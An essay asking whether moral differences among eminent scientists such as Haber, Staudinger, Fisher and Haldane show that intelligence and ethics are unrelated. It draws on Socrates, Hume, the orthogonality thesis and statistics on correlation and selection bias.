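# Do the moral differences among eminent scientists show that intelligence and ethics are unconnected?

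## The argument and what it claims

Albert Einstein and Werner Heisenberg both won the Nobel Prize in Physics and were among the most eminent physicists of the twentieth century. After Hitler took power in 1933, Einstein refused to return to Germany and denounced the Nazi regime from abroad, while Heisenberg stayed and later worked on its wartime uranium project.

Some of the ablest scientists opposed tyranny and war, while others served dictatorships or developed poison gas. Such contrasts come up in an old dispute over whether intelligence makes people good. Most people in the dispute use "intelligence" to mean general mental ability, roughly what IQ tests measure. The argument is that if scientists this able can differ so much morally, intelligence has little to do with morality. The question has recently become practical, because people who expect very intelligent machines disagree about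 whether those machines would be good without special effort.

### The argument in four steps

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Eminent scientists are highly intelligent.
2. Eminent scientists differ widely in their moral and political views and in their conduct.
3. If intelligence made people moral, highly intelligent people would not differ so much.
4. So intelligence does not make people moral.

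A reader signing as Tom Bouely made a blunt version of the argument in 2023, in comment 11 on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *Why am I not terrified of AI?* He wrote that "the orthogonality thesis seems basically correct even when applied to people." This thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any goal. Bouely's first examples were Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who made important contributions to statistics and biology but also pioneered eugenics, the programme of improving humanity by controlling who has children. He also cited the chemist Fritz Haber, who turned chlorine into a weapon for the German army in the First World War, and Hitler's rocket engineers, who designed the missiles that fell on Britain and knew that concentration-camp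 prisoners were building them. He added brilliant professors who exploit their graduate students, and warned that people who assume the clever are decent will overlook the bullies whose work they admire.

Aaronson had used much the same history to argue for the opposite conclusion. He thinks that education has improved people's goals as well as their power to reach them, with the end of slavery among the results, and he counts Heisenberg as one of only a few first-rate scientists on Hitler's side. *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (Dung 2024) explains the reasoning behind this view before arguing against applying it to machines. Other things being equal, a smarter person should reason and learn better about everything, including morality. The physicists who left Germany seem to support this. Whether Heisenberg is an exception, as Aaronson thinks, or proof of the opposite view depends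 on how many others were like him, and the four steps don't include a count.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the three premises must accept the conclusion. Its weakness is that "made people moral" is ambiguous. If "made" means "guaranteed", the third premise is hard to deny, and a single immoral scientist is enough to prove the conclusion. But hardly anybody disputes the conclusion in that sense, and Aaronson himself says that intelligence is neither necessary nor sufficient for good moral decisions. If "made" means "tended to make", the third premise needs support that Bouely's comment doesn't give, namely a figure for how much moral difference to expect among people under the same helpful influence, and another group to compare the scientists with.

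### Eminence as a rough sign of intelligence

Eminence is lasting recognition from other scientists for scientific work. The psychologist Anne Roe studied 64 of the most eminent scientists in the United States, all men, who were picked by panels of experts in each field (Roe 1952). *Roe's scientists* (2013), a blog post about her papers, reports that these men scored much higher than scientists or PhDs in general on tests hard enough to tell the very able apart.

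So the premise that eminent scientists are highly intelligent is safe as a claim about averages, but much less safe for any one of them. Verbal scores in the group ranged from 121 to 177 on an IQ-like scale, and about one adult in twelve scores 121 or higher.

Luis Alvarez, one of the 64, shows how loosely test scores and scientific achievement can be related. According to the magazine Nautilus, at about ten he took the test that the Stanford psychologist Lewis Terman used to pick children for a long study of the gifted. He scored too low to get in, but won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1968. William Shockley, another future laureate in physics, also failed to qualify, and Kell (2018) notes that none of the children Terman accepted ever won a Nobel Prize. This proves less than it seems to, because laureates are so rare, and one childhood test so unreliable, that even a sound method would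 probably have missed them.

Eminence also takes drive, training, opportunity and luck. Two equally famous scientists may therefore differ in general ability, in which case comparing their morals does not hold ability constant. The ambition that carries someone to the top of a field may also make them more willing to work for whoever pays for the laboratory. If so, a poor moral record among famous scientists could come from their ambition and have little to do with their intelligence.

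### Four things "ethics" may mean

The premise that scientists differ in their morals combines several things that do not always go together in one person. Moral judgement is what someone concludes is right or wrong, and how well they reason about it. Political views are opinions about parties, policies and forms of government. Moral motivation is how far someone wants to do what they judge to be right. Moral conduct is what they do.

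The examples of Galton and Pearson concern moral judgement. Both concluded that eugenics was right, and most people now think they were badly wrong. But someone can support eugenics out of a sincere wish to do good, and be kind to everyone they meet.

Two physicists can hold opposing political views without either having worse moral principles, weaker motives or worse conduct than the other. Both might believe that a nuclear war would be the worst thing that could happen, yet one might campaign for disarmament and the other for a larger arsenal because they disagree about what deters an enemy.

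Motivation is harder to observe. Suppose one of the rocket engineers judged slave labour to be wrong but carried on because he wanted above all to build rockets. His judgement was sound, but it did not motivate him enough to stop. A colleague may have done the same work out of fear for his family, or because he saw nothing wrong in it, so a historian cannot tell from the work alone why a man did it. Dung's defence of the orthogonality thesis depends on this gap between knowing and wanting. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Someone whose only final goal is for his football team to win has a reason to keep that goal, because if it changed he might join the other side. He can know that there are worthier things to want, but by the standard of his goal, this knowledge gives him no reason to start wanting them.

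The example of the professor who exploits his students concerns conduct. He may still agree that exploitation is wrong, argue well for that view in a seminar and vote for parties that would punish it.

Aaronson made a related distinction in his answer to Bouely. In his experience, kindliness does not correlate at all with education or intelligence, but the ability to make morally justified decisions in unfamiliar situations clearly correlates with both. He offers no data for either claim, but his answer is reasonable, and a list of unkind geniuses would be weak evidence against it.

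### Socrates and Hume

The oldest part of the dispute is whether a person can know what is right and still do wrong. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates describes the common opinion that people often know what is best but do something else because pleasure, pain or fear overcomes them. He says this opinion treats knowledge like a slave that any other force can drag about.

Socrates denies that a person can know what is better and still be overcome by pleasure. He first gets his opponents to admit that when they call a pleasure bad, they mean only that it leads to greater pains later or deprives them of greater pleasures. If so, a man who gives in to drink has made a mistake in measuring, because he has given up a larger good for a smaller one now. He lacked skill in weighing near pleasures and pains against distant ones, which is a kind of knowledge. Being overcome by pleasure is therefore,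 in Plato's words, "ignorance in the highest degree", and "no one willingly goes after evil or what he thinks to be evil". The argument depends mostly on the opening admission, which a reader who thinks there are other goods besides pleasure can refuse.

Plato's *Meno* has a shorter argument that anyone who desires something evil must have mistaken it for something good. Evil harms whoever gets it, people who are harmed are miserable, and nobody wants to be miserable. This works for evils that harm the person who desires them, but Haber's chlorine harmed other people. To apply the argument to him, a follower of Socrates has to add that doing wrong harms the wrongdoer, which Socrates maintains in other dialogues.

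Brilliant wrongdoers do not refute Socrates, though. Later in the *Meno* he lists quickness of apprehension and memory, which are close to what intelligence tests measure, among the qualities that do good or harm depending on whether wisdom guides them. He concludes that virtue is "either wholly or partly wisdom". A Socratic can grant that Haber had a very quick mind and deny that he knew what was good. Socrates then challenges his own conclusion with a list of eminent men. If virtue were knowledge, people could teach it, yet Themistocles had his son trained as a superb horseman and nobody ever called the son wise or good. The argument from scientists targets the more modern belief that general mental ability brings moral knowledge with it.

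David Hume took the other side in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where he writes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He argues that reasoning relates ideas to one another, as in arithmetic, and discovers causes and effects, but that neither moves anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay what he owes, and someone who cares about neither a cause nor its effect will do nothing on learning that they are connected. In Hume's view, the impulse to act comes from desire or aversion, and reasoning only directs it. Reason cannot stop an action either, because that would take an opposing impulse, which reason cannot produce.

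Hume's second argument is that a passion, like thirst, does not represent anything, so it cannot be false or conflict with the truth. A critic can fault only the beliefs that come with it, such as the belief that the thing someone fears exists, or that the means they have chosen will work. If those beliefs are true, Hume says, it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger.

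Hume says he is arguing against the idea that reason and passion fight and that reason ought to win. Mattey, in a commentary on the section, traces this idea back at least to Plato's *Republic*. The Socrates of the *Protagoras* also rejects the idea of such a fight, but for a different reason. He thinks knowledge always prevails, whereas Hume thinks reason has no force of its own with which to oppose passion.

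On Hume's view, two scientists can agree on every fact and every inference and still want opposite things, without either making an error. But he gives intelligence more influence than the word "slave" suggests. He says that people lose a passion as soon as they discover that it rests on a false belief, just as he would stop longing for a fruit if someone convinced him that it tasted bad. A scientist whose contempt for some group of people rests on bad biology might lose it by learning better biology. If many ugly passions rest on false beliefs, people who reason well will have fewer of them, and intelligence and decency will tend to go together even though Hume is right about reason.

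### Three things "no link" may mean

The claim that intelligence and ethics are unconnected may mean that any combination of the two is possible, which is the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which overlaps with what tests measure but isn't the same. He allows small exceptions: a very simple mind could not hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay clever for long. He says the thesis is supported by Hume's theory that beliefs alone don't motivate people, but doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs did motivate people by themselves, a strong enough desire could outweigh them, or a very intelligent agent might never come to hold them. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain on every day of the week except Tuesday. The man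 may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. Bostrom adds in a footnote that his claim is about logical possibility.

One person is enough to show that a combination of ability and conduct is possible. Haber, for example, shows that great scientific ability can go with making poison gas.

A much stronger claim is that ability and sound moral judgement are uncorrelated. A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two things rise and fall together, with 0 for no linear relation. Haber's case has almost no bearing on this claim. Suppose, for illustration, that the correlation is 0.3 and that both traits follow the bell curve. People three standard deviations above the mean in ability, a level that about one in 740 people reach, would then average 0.9 standard deviations above the mean in moral judgement, but about one in six of them would still judge worse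 than the average person. With no correlation, half of them would. A long list of brilliant people with terrible views is therefore compatible with either correlation. A survey of a few thousand ordinary people could show which is right, though either result would still allow for someone like Haber.

The name of the thesis can confuse readers, because statisticians often use "orthogonal" for uncorrelated variables. Aaronson accepts the claim about possibility in full, as he told a critic in the same comment thread. He rejects the practical version and proposes replacing it with a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". The joke fits the statistics, because a correlation is the cosine of the angle between two variables when each is measured from its average. A correlation of 0.3 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees.

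Finally, "no link" may mean that moral views do not converge even among the ablest people. Two great physicists, both kind and careful with evidence, might still disagree after years of argument about whether it is ever right to bomb a city to end a war. Their disagreement would count against convergence, at least at human levels of ability. It would not show that ability and good judgement fail to rise together among other people, or that a brilliant person can have bad aims, since neither physicist does.

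## What a list of cases can and cannot prove

Philipp Lenard won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1905 for research on cathode rays. Under Hitler he supported Nazi racial ideology and led a campaign for "Aryan physics". His case, like Haber's, shows that great scientific ability does not guarantee good conduct, however many other physicists behaved decently.

In *Nobelists Gone Wild*, Lilienfeld, Basterfield and colleagues (2021) discuss a close parallel, Nobel laureates in science who held strange beliefs, and call such cases "existence proofs". Kary Mullis, for example, invented the standard method of copying DNA and also defended astrology. Lilienfeld and colleagues conclude that very high intelligence offers "scant immunity against irrationality". The case histories alone can't support that conclusion, because judging how much intelligence helps requires knowing how often less intelligent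 people hold such beliefs. They also cite studies in which test scores hardly correlated with common errors of reasoning, and they acknowledge that nobody knows whether laureates are more prone to strange ideas than other scientists.

### How much difference to expect

To test the premise that highly intelligent people would not differ so much if intelligence made them moral, we can extend the earlier example of a correlation of 0.3 to other values. We again assume that scores for ability and morality both follow the bell curve, with a correlation of r between them. People exactly 3 standard deviations above average in ability (an IQ of 145) will then have moral scores that average 3r standard deviations above the population mean, with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). The table gives the results for four values of r.

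| Correlation (r) | Share below average in morality | Per 1,000, at least 2 SD below average | Per 1,000, at least 2 SD above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 23 | 23 |
| 0.1 | 38% | 10 | 44 |
| 0.3 | 17% | 1.2 | 124 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.03 | 282 |

If intelligence and morality correlated at r = 0.3, the moral scores of these people would have a standard deviation of 0.95, so they would vary almost as much as everybody else's. Two of them chosen at random would differ by 1.08 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.13 for two people from the whole population. No biographer could notice a reduction that small. A link of this size would therefore still produce wide moral differences among brilliant people, and the premise fails unless "made people moral" means a much stronger link.

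Even if intelligence and ethics are correlated, one should not expect the most brilliant people to be the most moral. *Why the tails come apart* (2015), an essay on extreme scores, uses the example of basketball. Height helps, and the average NBA player is about 6 feet 7 inches tall, but many thousands of American men are taller than that and don't play in the NBA. On a scatter plot, two correlated traits form a tilted ellipse. The essay explains that an ellipse has no sharp corner, so the point furthest to the right is not the highest.

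The extreme cases are more informative, provided that someone counts them. Some brilliant people would be morally dreadful whether r = 0 or r = 0.3, but there would be about nineteen times as many of them at r = 0. The ratio of moral heroes to moral monsters among brilliant people would change even more. If heroes are at least 2 standard deviations above the moral average and monsters at least 2 below, the ratio would be one to one at r = 0 and about a hundred to one at r = 0.3.

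For the sake of the arithmetic, these estimates treat morality as a single, normally distributed score, but nobody has such a scale. Someone may judge well and act badly, or be brave in politics and cruel at home, and a single score would hide these differences. The bell curve is also least reliable at its ends, which is where the figure of 1.2 per 1,000 comes from. If terrible conduct depends mostly on circumstances, such as living under a dictatorship, the true rates could be many times higher in some countries and close to zero in others. The general pattern is more reliable than the exact figures. A moderate correlation leaves a lot of variation, and it affects how common extreme cases are far more than whether any exist.

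### The cost of choosing the cases

How much one terrible scientist counts as evidence depends on how he was chosen. Suppose someone is drawn at random from people at this level of ability and turns out to be at least 2 standard deviations below average in morality. The chance of that is 23 in 1,000 if the correlation between intelligence and morality is 0, and 1.2 in 1,000 if it is 0.3. The draw therefore favours a correlation of 0 by about 19 to 1. Someone who had thought the two values equally likely should now be about 95% confident that there is no correlation.

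Now suppose that a writer searches all 1,000 names for a bad one. The search is almost certain to succeed if r = 0, but it still succeeds 69% of the time if r = 0.3. Finding at least one such person therefore favours r = 0 by only about 1.4 to 1, which would move the same reader from 50% to 59%. Nearly all of the evidence is lost, even if the person and the crimes are the same as in the earlier example.

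In a larger pool even that small advantage disappears. Among 5,000 people at this level, a correlation of 0.3 would produce about six who are morally dreadful, enough for a longer list than the one Tom Bouely gave in his comment to Aaronson. With no correlation there would be about 114. So if a list of six were complete, it would be strong evidence that intelligence and morality go together. A short list of villains is evidence against a link only if the writer has left out many more, and readers can't tell from the list how many were left out.

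*Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (2015), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, makes the same mistake on purpose. It opens with a long list of cardiologists who committed fraud, harassed colleagues, abused children or hired a hitman, and seems to conclude that something is wrong with the profession. The author then admits that he chose cardiologists more or less at random and knows of no evidence that they behave worse than anyone else. The robbers in the title come from a fallacy that Alyssa Vance had described. China has over a billion people, so if one in a thousand is a robber, a hostile writer can find a million true examples without showing anything about the Chinese in general. Readers who know not to generalise from one anecdote are much less wary of a hundred. The post recommends asking how large the group is and whether its rate of wrongdoing is higher than that of other groups.

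Lilienfeld and colleagues list 21 Nobel laureates with odd beliefs, describing seven at length and naming the other fourteen in a table. Basterfield, Lilienfeld and colleagues (2020), in *The Nobel Disease*, put the number of science laureates at more than 600, so the 21 make up at most about 3.5%. The true share could be higher, since the list may have missed laureates who kept such beliefs private. There is also no comparable figure for other scientists, because nobody has searched the letters and interviews of 600 ordinary chemists for equally strange beliefs, and newspapers don't report their opinions as they do those of laureates.

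A list of admirable scientists has the same weakness. Someone who names ten physicists who resisted Hitler and concludes that intelligence makes people good has also selected only the cases that fit from a large pool.

### Comparing scientists with one another

One way round the problem is to study a whole group of scientists and ask whether the ablest behave best. But if they all have much the same ability, differences in ability can't explain much of the difference in their morals, a limitation statisticians call range restriction.

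*Direct Selection*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, gives an example with real data. Several hundred people had taken both of the main American college admission tests, the SAT and the ACT. Their scores on the two tests correlated at 0.66, but the correlation was only 0.43 among those who scored above 1200 on the SAT, as students at an elite college might. The tests still measured the same things, but much of the original correlation had come from people who scored low on both, and the cutoff excluded them.

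Hunter, Schmidt and Le (2006), in *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings*, give the formula for a group chosen by its scores on one of the two measures:

restricted r = ur / √(1 + (u² − 1)r²)

Here r is the correlation in the whole population, and u is the standard deviation of ability in the chosen group divided by its standard deviation in the population. Suppose that r = 0.3 and u = 0.4, which is roughly the value of u for a group made up of everyone with an IQ above 121. The numerator is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, the denominator is √(1 − 0.84 × 0.09) = 0.96, and the correlation falls to about 0.12.

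This makes a real link hard to see. In the general population, a study of about 85 people would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 by the usual statistical standard. In the restricted group, it would need about 500 people for the same chance, which is most of the science laureates to date. Measurement error makes the link even harder to see, as Hunter and colleagues explain, and a historian's judgement of a dead scientist's character contains plenty of error. If only half of the variation in such judgements reflected real differences in character, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.21 in the whole population and about 0.09 in the restricted group.

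The formula can also be reversed to estimate the full correlation from the restricted one. R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range*, a help page for the statistics language R, gives the calculation, which raises the correlation from 0.43 among high SAT scorers to 0.68, close to the true 0.66. This works because the spread of SAT scores is known in both groups, but few historians have test scores for the people they write about.

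Range restriction can't explain every failure to find a link, though. The 64 eminent scientists whom Anne Roe tested had verbal scores from 121 to 177. In a group of that size, a range of 56 points suggests a standard deviation of about 12, which is 0.8 of the general population's. That would reduce a correlation of 0.3 only to 0.24. The estimate is rough, since her scores may not have followed a bell curve, but eminent scientists may vary more in ability than their reputation suggests.

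Cutting off the ends of a distribution, known as range restriction, lowers the correlation but does not systematically change the slope, according to a post from the American Mathematical Society. The slope is the average gain in one trait for each extra point of the other. At r = 0.3, people 3 standard deviations above average in ability would still average 0.9 standard deviations above average in morality, however little they differed in ability among themselves. The effect would therefore appear in the gap between the group and other people, and a list of scientists leaves out that comparison.

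### When ruthlessness helps a career

The formula applies only to groups chosen directly by their ability scores, and Le and Schmidt (2006) note that such selection is rare. Prize committees and historians choose people for their work. If success in science takes ambition and a willingness to push others aside as well as intelligence, the selection also depends on moral character, and the distortion can be much larger.

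Sackett, Lievens and colleagues (2007), in *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations*, simulated this kind of selection. They took two uncorrelated traits, added the scores and kept the half of the people with the highest totals. Among those people, the correlation was −0.47. Anyone with a low score on one trait needed a high score on the other to be selected, so those who remained tended to be strong on one and weaker on the other. When the traits had a correlation of 0.50 before selection, the same process reduced it to 0.05.

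The effect also appears in real data on 1,787 students who had passed the entrance examination for medical and dental schools in Belgium. About 30% of candidates passed. Among these students, scores on the general ability and science knowledge tests correlated at only 0.13, although ability and knowledge are usually strongly correlated. Both tests had counted towards the total that decided admission. When the researchers corrected for this selection, the correlation was 0.46.

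Among scientists, this kind of selection can create two opposite illusions at once. Suppose that eminence depends in equal parts on ability, ruthlessness and everything else, such as luck and a good teacher, and that these are unconnected in the general population. The most eminent person in every thousand would then average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean in both ability and ruthlessness, so someone who compared this group with the public might wrongly conclude that ability makes people ruthless. Within the group, however, ability and ruthlessness would correlate at about −0.45, because the less able members had needed more ruthlessness or more luck to become eminent. Comparing only the scientists with one another could therefore lead to the equally mistaken conclusion that ability makes people kind.

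The same process can hide a real link between ability and ruthlessness. If the correlation between them were −0.3, so that abler people tended to be less ruthless, eminent people would still be about 1.5 standard deviations more ruthless than average, because ruthlessness had helped them become eminent. If the correlation were 0.50, the two could look unconnected in a comparison among successful people, as in the simulation.

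It is uncertain how far any of this applies to science, because that depends on whether ruthlessness can make up for a lack of ability. If a scientist instead has to be able enough to get a post and then pushy enough to keep it, the distortion is milder. When Sackett and colleagues selected on one trait and then on the other, a correlation of 0.50 fell only to 0.35. The evidence on character is also indirect. Lilienfeld and colleagues cite research by Feist (1998) in which more creative scientists tended to be more dominant, confident and ambitious. Those traits overlap with narcissism, but a dominant person need not be ruthless, and Lilienfeld's group knew of no systematic evidence that laureates are more narcissistic than other scientists or the public. Science may also select against ruthlessness, since colleagues prefer to work with people they can trust.

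### What better evidence needs

Better evidence starts with a defined group, such as every full professor of physics in one country on a given date. The researcher has to decide who belongs to the group and what counts as acting well or badly before reading the biographies. Otherwise, what the researcher learns about particular people can influence whom the study includes and how it classifies their conduct.

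The study must also count everyone, including people who did nothing remarkable. Most professors under a dictatorship neither denounce it nor design its weapons. They seldom appear in arguments about intelligence and ethics, but nobody can work out a rate without them. If the records are too thin to judge someone, the study should report that person as unknown instead of dropping them.

There also has to be a fair comparison group. In the 1970s Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, and the surgeon Ewan Cameron gave large doses of vitamin C to 100 patients with advanced cancer and compared them with 1,000 patients from the same hospital who had not taken it. The treated patients seemed to live three to four times longer. But the groups were not matched for age or stage of disease, and three later, properly controlled trials at the Mayo Clinic found no benefit.

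When comparing scientists with other people, opportunity is the hardest thing to match. Fritz Haber could turn chlorine into a weapon because he was a great chemist with influence in the German army. A grocer with the same conscience would not appear in the history books. Comparing Haber with the average grocer therefore confuses how bad a man was with how much he was able to do. It would be better to compare him with less able people of the same age, country and influence, perhaps officials or factory managers. Even then the match would be rough, because ability helps people gain influence.

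Such a study could be quite small. Suppose a historian drew twenty names at random from a complete list of people at the level of ability in the table, and could place each of them above or below the public's moral average. If there were no correlation between intelligence and ethics, about ten should fall below the average, compared with three or four if the correlation were 0.3. Finding ten below it would be about 270 times as likely with no correlation as with a correlation of 0.3.

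## Individual scientists compared

A random sample can show how common a behavior is but not why people acted as they did, which letters, speeches and biographies can sometimes explain. When two scientists worked in the same field at the same time and had similar standing, a difference in ability is unlikely to explain why one made a weapon and the other condemned it.

Two scientists who took different sides over a weapon may have disagreed about a fact, such as whether it would shorten the war. They may have had different final goals. They may have wanted the same things for the world but felt loyal to different countries, parties or colleagues. Or they may have agreed about everything and acted differently because one was braver or had less to lose. A simple test is to ask whether they would still have disagreed if both had accepted the same facts. The test can mislead, because people easily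 believe whatever helps their own side. So it also helps to check whether each of them required as much evidence to believe a charge against a friend as against an enemy.

### Haber and Staudinger on poison gas

Fritz Haber and Hermann Staudinger were German chemists who both taught at the technical university in Karlsruhe before the First World War. Both won the Nobel Prize, Haber for making ammonia from nitrogen in the air and Staudinger for showing that rubber and plastics consist of very long molecules. When the war began in 1914, Haber was running a research institute in Berlin, and Staudinger had moved to Zurich in neutral Switzerland.

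Haber turned his institute into a centre of gas research for the army, according to the online encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, and in April 1915 he supervised the release of chlorine at Ypres. The chemist Otto Hahn, whom Haber recruited, recalled in his memoirs objecting that gas would break the Hague Conventions. Haber answered that the French had already used gas in rifle ammunition, and that it would save countless lives if it ended the war sooner. Science in School's *Experiments in integrity* gives a similar account of his reasons and adds that he put his country's interests above everything else.

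The forecast was wrong. Bunsen-Magazin's *Haber at 150* (2019) recounts that Britain and France had their own gas within months. By the end of the war almost 30% of German shells contained gas, yet its strategic value was low. Haber could not have known this in 1915, but he knew it by the time of his 1920 to 1923 speeches, which appear in the University of Stuttgart's *The Soldier at the Western Front*, and he still defended gas. He argued that soldiers who fired steel despised chemical weapons much as knights had once despised firearms. So his case cannot have rested only on the belief that gas would shorten the war.

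Staudinger used his technical knowledge to reach a different conclusion. In 1917, after the United States entered the war, he compared the industrial resources of the two sides and judged that Germany could not win. In 1919 he warned in the journal of the Red Cross that modern technology, and gas in particular, had made war far more destructive. Haber accused him of harming Germany when it was at its weakest, a complaint about loyalty that more knowledge of chemistry would not have resolved.

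It is hard to say how much of the contrast was due to character, because Staudinger could publish in Zurich what would have been dangerous to publish in Berlin. By 1934 he was a professor in Freiburg. The philosopher Martin Heidegger, then rector of the university, informed on him, and the Gestapo investigated his wartime pacifism. That year Staudinger published an article on the value of chemistry to the German people, and he kept his post.

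Haber's wife, Clara Immerwahr, is in some ways a better comparison, since she lived in Berlin under the same pressures. She had a doctorate in chemistry and, according to the University of Stuttgart's page, called chemical warfare a "perversion of science". She killed herself shortly after the attack at Ypres. Few of her papers survive, so historians still disagree about how far Haber's work on gas explains her death.

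People could accept Haber's argument without sharing his loyalties. The British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane fought against Germany in the war and later became a communist. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) mentions that in the 1920s he defended chemical weapons as more humane than conventional ones.

### Fisher and Haldane on eugenics

Haldane, R. A. Fisher and the American Sewall Wright founded population genetics, the mathematical study of how gene frequencies change. Haldane and Fisher were born two years apart, both worked at University College London in the 1930s, and both served as president of Britain's Genetical Society. Fisher was a conservative.

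Fisher and Haldane both supported eugenics at first. Fisher helped to found the Cambridge University Eugenics Society, and Haldane sat on the founding council of its Oxford counterpart. According to *Ronald Fisher and group selection*, Haldane praised the chapters in which Fisher blamed the fall of civilisations on low birth rates among their ablest people. In 1939 Haldane signed a manifesto in which 23 geneticists looked forward to raising the average person nearly to the level of the best. Bodmer, Bailey and colleagues (2021) point out in *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher* that this went far beyond anything Fisher had proposed.

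Fisher and Haldane disagreed mainly about how much heredity explains. Fisher thought that differences in ability between social classes were largely inherited. Haldane wrote in 1924 that nobody could settle this without investigation, because the same genes may have different effects in different surroundings. Aylward and colleagues trace the two mathematicians' disagreement, which lasted decades, partly to what they studied at university. Fisher, at Cambridge, studied the work of William Bateson, who emphasised inherited factors. Haldane, at Oxford, was taught that every visible trait is a product of both heredity and environment.

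Political differences also mattered. Haldane accused eugenicists of opposing help for poor children, and called this opposition "a curious policy to combat evils due to economic inequality by perpetuating that inequality". Fisher also wanted talented children to rise from any class, but he mainly wanted the more successful classes to have more children, and he proposed family allowances to help them afford it.

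The debate over sterilisation shows how people can agree on a calculation and still draw different conclusions. Suppose that a condition appears only in people who inherit the same gene variant from both parents. If that variant makes up a fraction q of all copies of the gene, and people choose partners without regard to it, a fraction q² of the population will have the condition. If none of those people have children, q falls to q/(1 + nq) after n generations. If 1% of people are affected at the start, q is 0.1. The number of cases then falls by 17% after one generation and 41% after three, but a tenfold reduction takes 22 generations. The Cambridge geneticist Reginald Punnett stressed how slow this was. Fisher stressed the 17%, and the Eugenics Society distributed thousands of copies of his paper. Fisher also doubted that a single gene was responsible. But neither man could have worked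 out from a model of inheritance, even a perfect one, whether a 17% reduction was worth sterilising people for.

In Britain, Fisher supported only voluntary sterilisation. Bodmer and colleagues emphasise this, although the official committee on which Fisher served would have let a parent or guardian consent for someone who could not.

### Von Verschuer and Lysenko

After the Second World War, Fisher and Haldane each had to judge a scientist who had served a dictatorship. Otmar von Verschuer had directed a leading German institute for human heredity and publicly supported Nazi racial policy. He gave expert evidence to a court that decided whom to sterilise, and collaborated with his former student Josef Mengele while Mengele was a doctor at Auschwitz. Weiss (2010), in *After the Fall*, describes how Verschuer rebuilt his career.

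In November 1948 the medical faculty at Frankfurt, which wanted to appoint von Verschuer, asked more than thirty foreign experts about his work and character. Twenty-one replied, and the dean counted only three replies as negative. One came from Lionel Penrose in London, who had always thought that the racial theories von Verschuer seemed to support were unscientific. Another came from the American Nobel laureate Hermann Muller, who respected von Verschuer's studies of twins but could not recommend a man he believed had largely agreed with the Nazis.

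Fisher's reply, dated 19 November, was warm. He wrote that the Nazi party "sincerely wished to benefit the German racial stock", especially by eliminating people with mental deficiencies. He had no doubt that von Verschuer had supported this, "as I should have done". Bodmer and colleagues argue that by elimination Fisher meant voluntary sterilisation, which was all he had ever advocated. But he was writing about German laws, and the German law of 1933 allowed courts to order sterilisation against a person's will. Either he had not found out how the law worked, or he cared less about consent than his British writings suggest, and the letter does not show which.

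Fisher's views on race do not fully explain his support for von Verschuer. In 1952 Fisher told UNESCO that human groups differ in their inborn intellectual and emotional capacities. Muller also thought such differences likely, though he gave more weight to environment, and he had refused to recommend von Verschuer. A kind letter does not prove sympathy for the Nazis either. Richard Goldschmidt, a Jewish geneticist who had lost his post in Berlin under Hitler, called von Verschuer "a fine and sympathetic person", though he added that German colleagues should establish how willingly he had gone along with the regime. Weiss suspects that Western geneticists were uniting against a threat from the Soviet Union, but she admits that the letters contain no direct evidence of this.

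The threat came from Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics and claimed that changes in a plant's surroundings could alter its heredity. *J. B. S. Haldane and Lysenkovschina* (deJong-Lambert, 2017) recounts that on 7 August 1948 Lysenko announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee supported his theories. Years earlier he had publicly accused the geneticists Nikolai Vavilov and Georgii Karpechenko of obstructing his work. Both later perished, according to *Lysenkoism Against Genetics*.

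Harland, Darlington and Fisher discussed Lysenko on the radio on 30 November, eleven days after Fisher had written his letter for von Verschuer (*Script of Contributions to the BBC Third Programme*, 1948). Haldane also took part. In *What Sort of Man is Lysenko?* (1948), Fisher asked whether Lysenko was a crank, an impatient peasant or an ambitious politician, and looked for the answer in one of Lysenko's speeches. Lysenko claimed to have changed a tomato's heredity by grafting. Anyone could have checked this within a year, but Lysenko had never suggested that they should. Fisher concluded that Lysenko wanted power, including "power to torture, power to kill".

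Haldane said he disagreed with Lysenko on many points but thought some of Lysenko's deepest arguments were correct. *A Dominant Character*, a Times Higher Education review of a biography of Haldane, reports his view that accounts of purges of scientists, including his friend Vavilov, "were only rumours". He wanted to read a full translation of the Moscow debate before passing judgement, according to *Sound and Fury*, a press report on the programme. The plant geneticist Otto Frankel accused Haldane of saying one thing to scientists and another to the public.

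Each man was much more careful with evidence against one dictatorship than with evidence against the other. Fisher read Lysenko's speech closely, but his letter contains no sign that he had read what von Verschuer published under Hitler, much of which was damning. Haldane talked to some Nazis and warned his students about them within months of Hitler's taking power, but fifteen years later he wanted 500 pages of translation before he would judge Lysenko. Both men could weigh evidence, but their politics influenced what they chose to examine, so their disagreement about the facts came partly from their different loyalties.

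Haldane's defence of Lysenko had some scientific content. In an essay from the 1940s, Haldane argued that Lysenko was right to keep selecting the best seed even from supposedly pure lines, because such lines gradually become mixed. He told readers who suspected a political motive to look up a paper he had published in 1936. His *In Defence of Genetics* asked biologists to appreciate both the positive and the negative elements in Lysenko's views. In *The Genetics Controversy*, a 1949 book review in The Spectator, Fisher replied that this was defence "by opening the gates to the enemy", since Haldane accepted Lysenko's claim to have turned spring wheat into winter wheat. According to Times Higher Education, Haldane left the Communist Party in 1950 because in the end he could not accept Lysenko's genetics.

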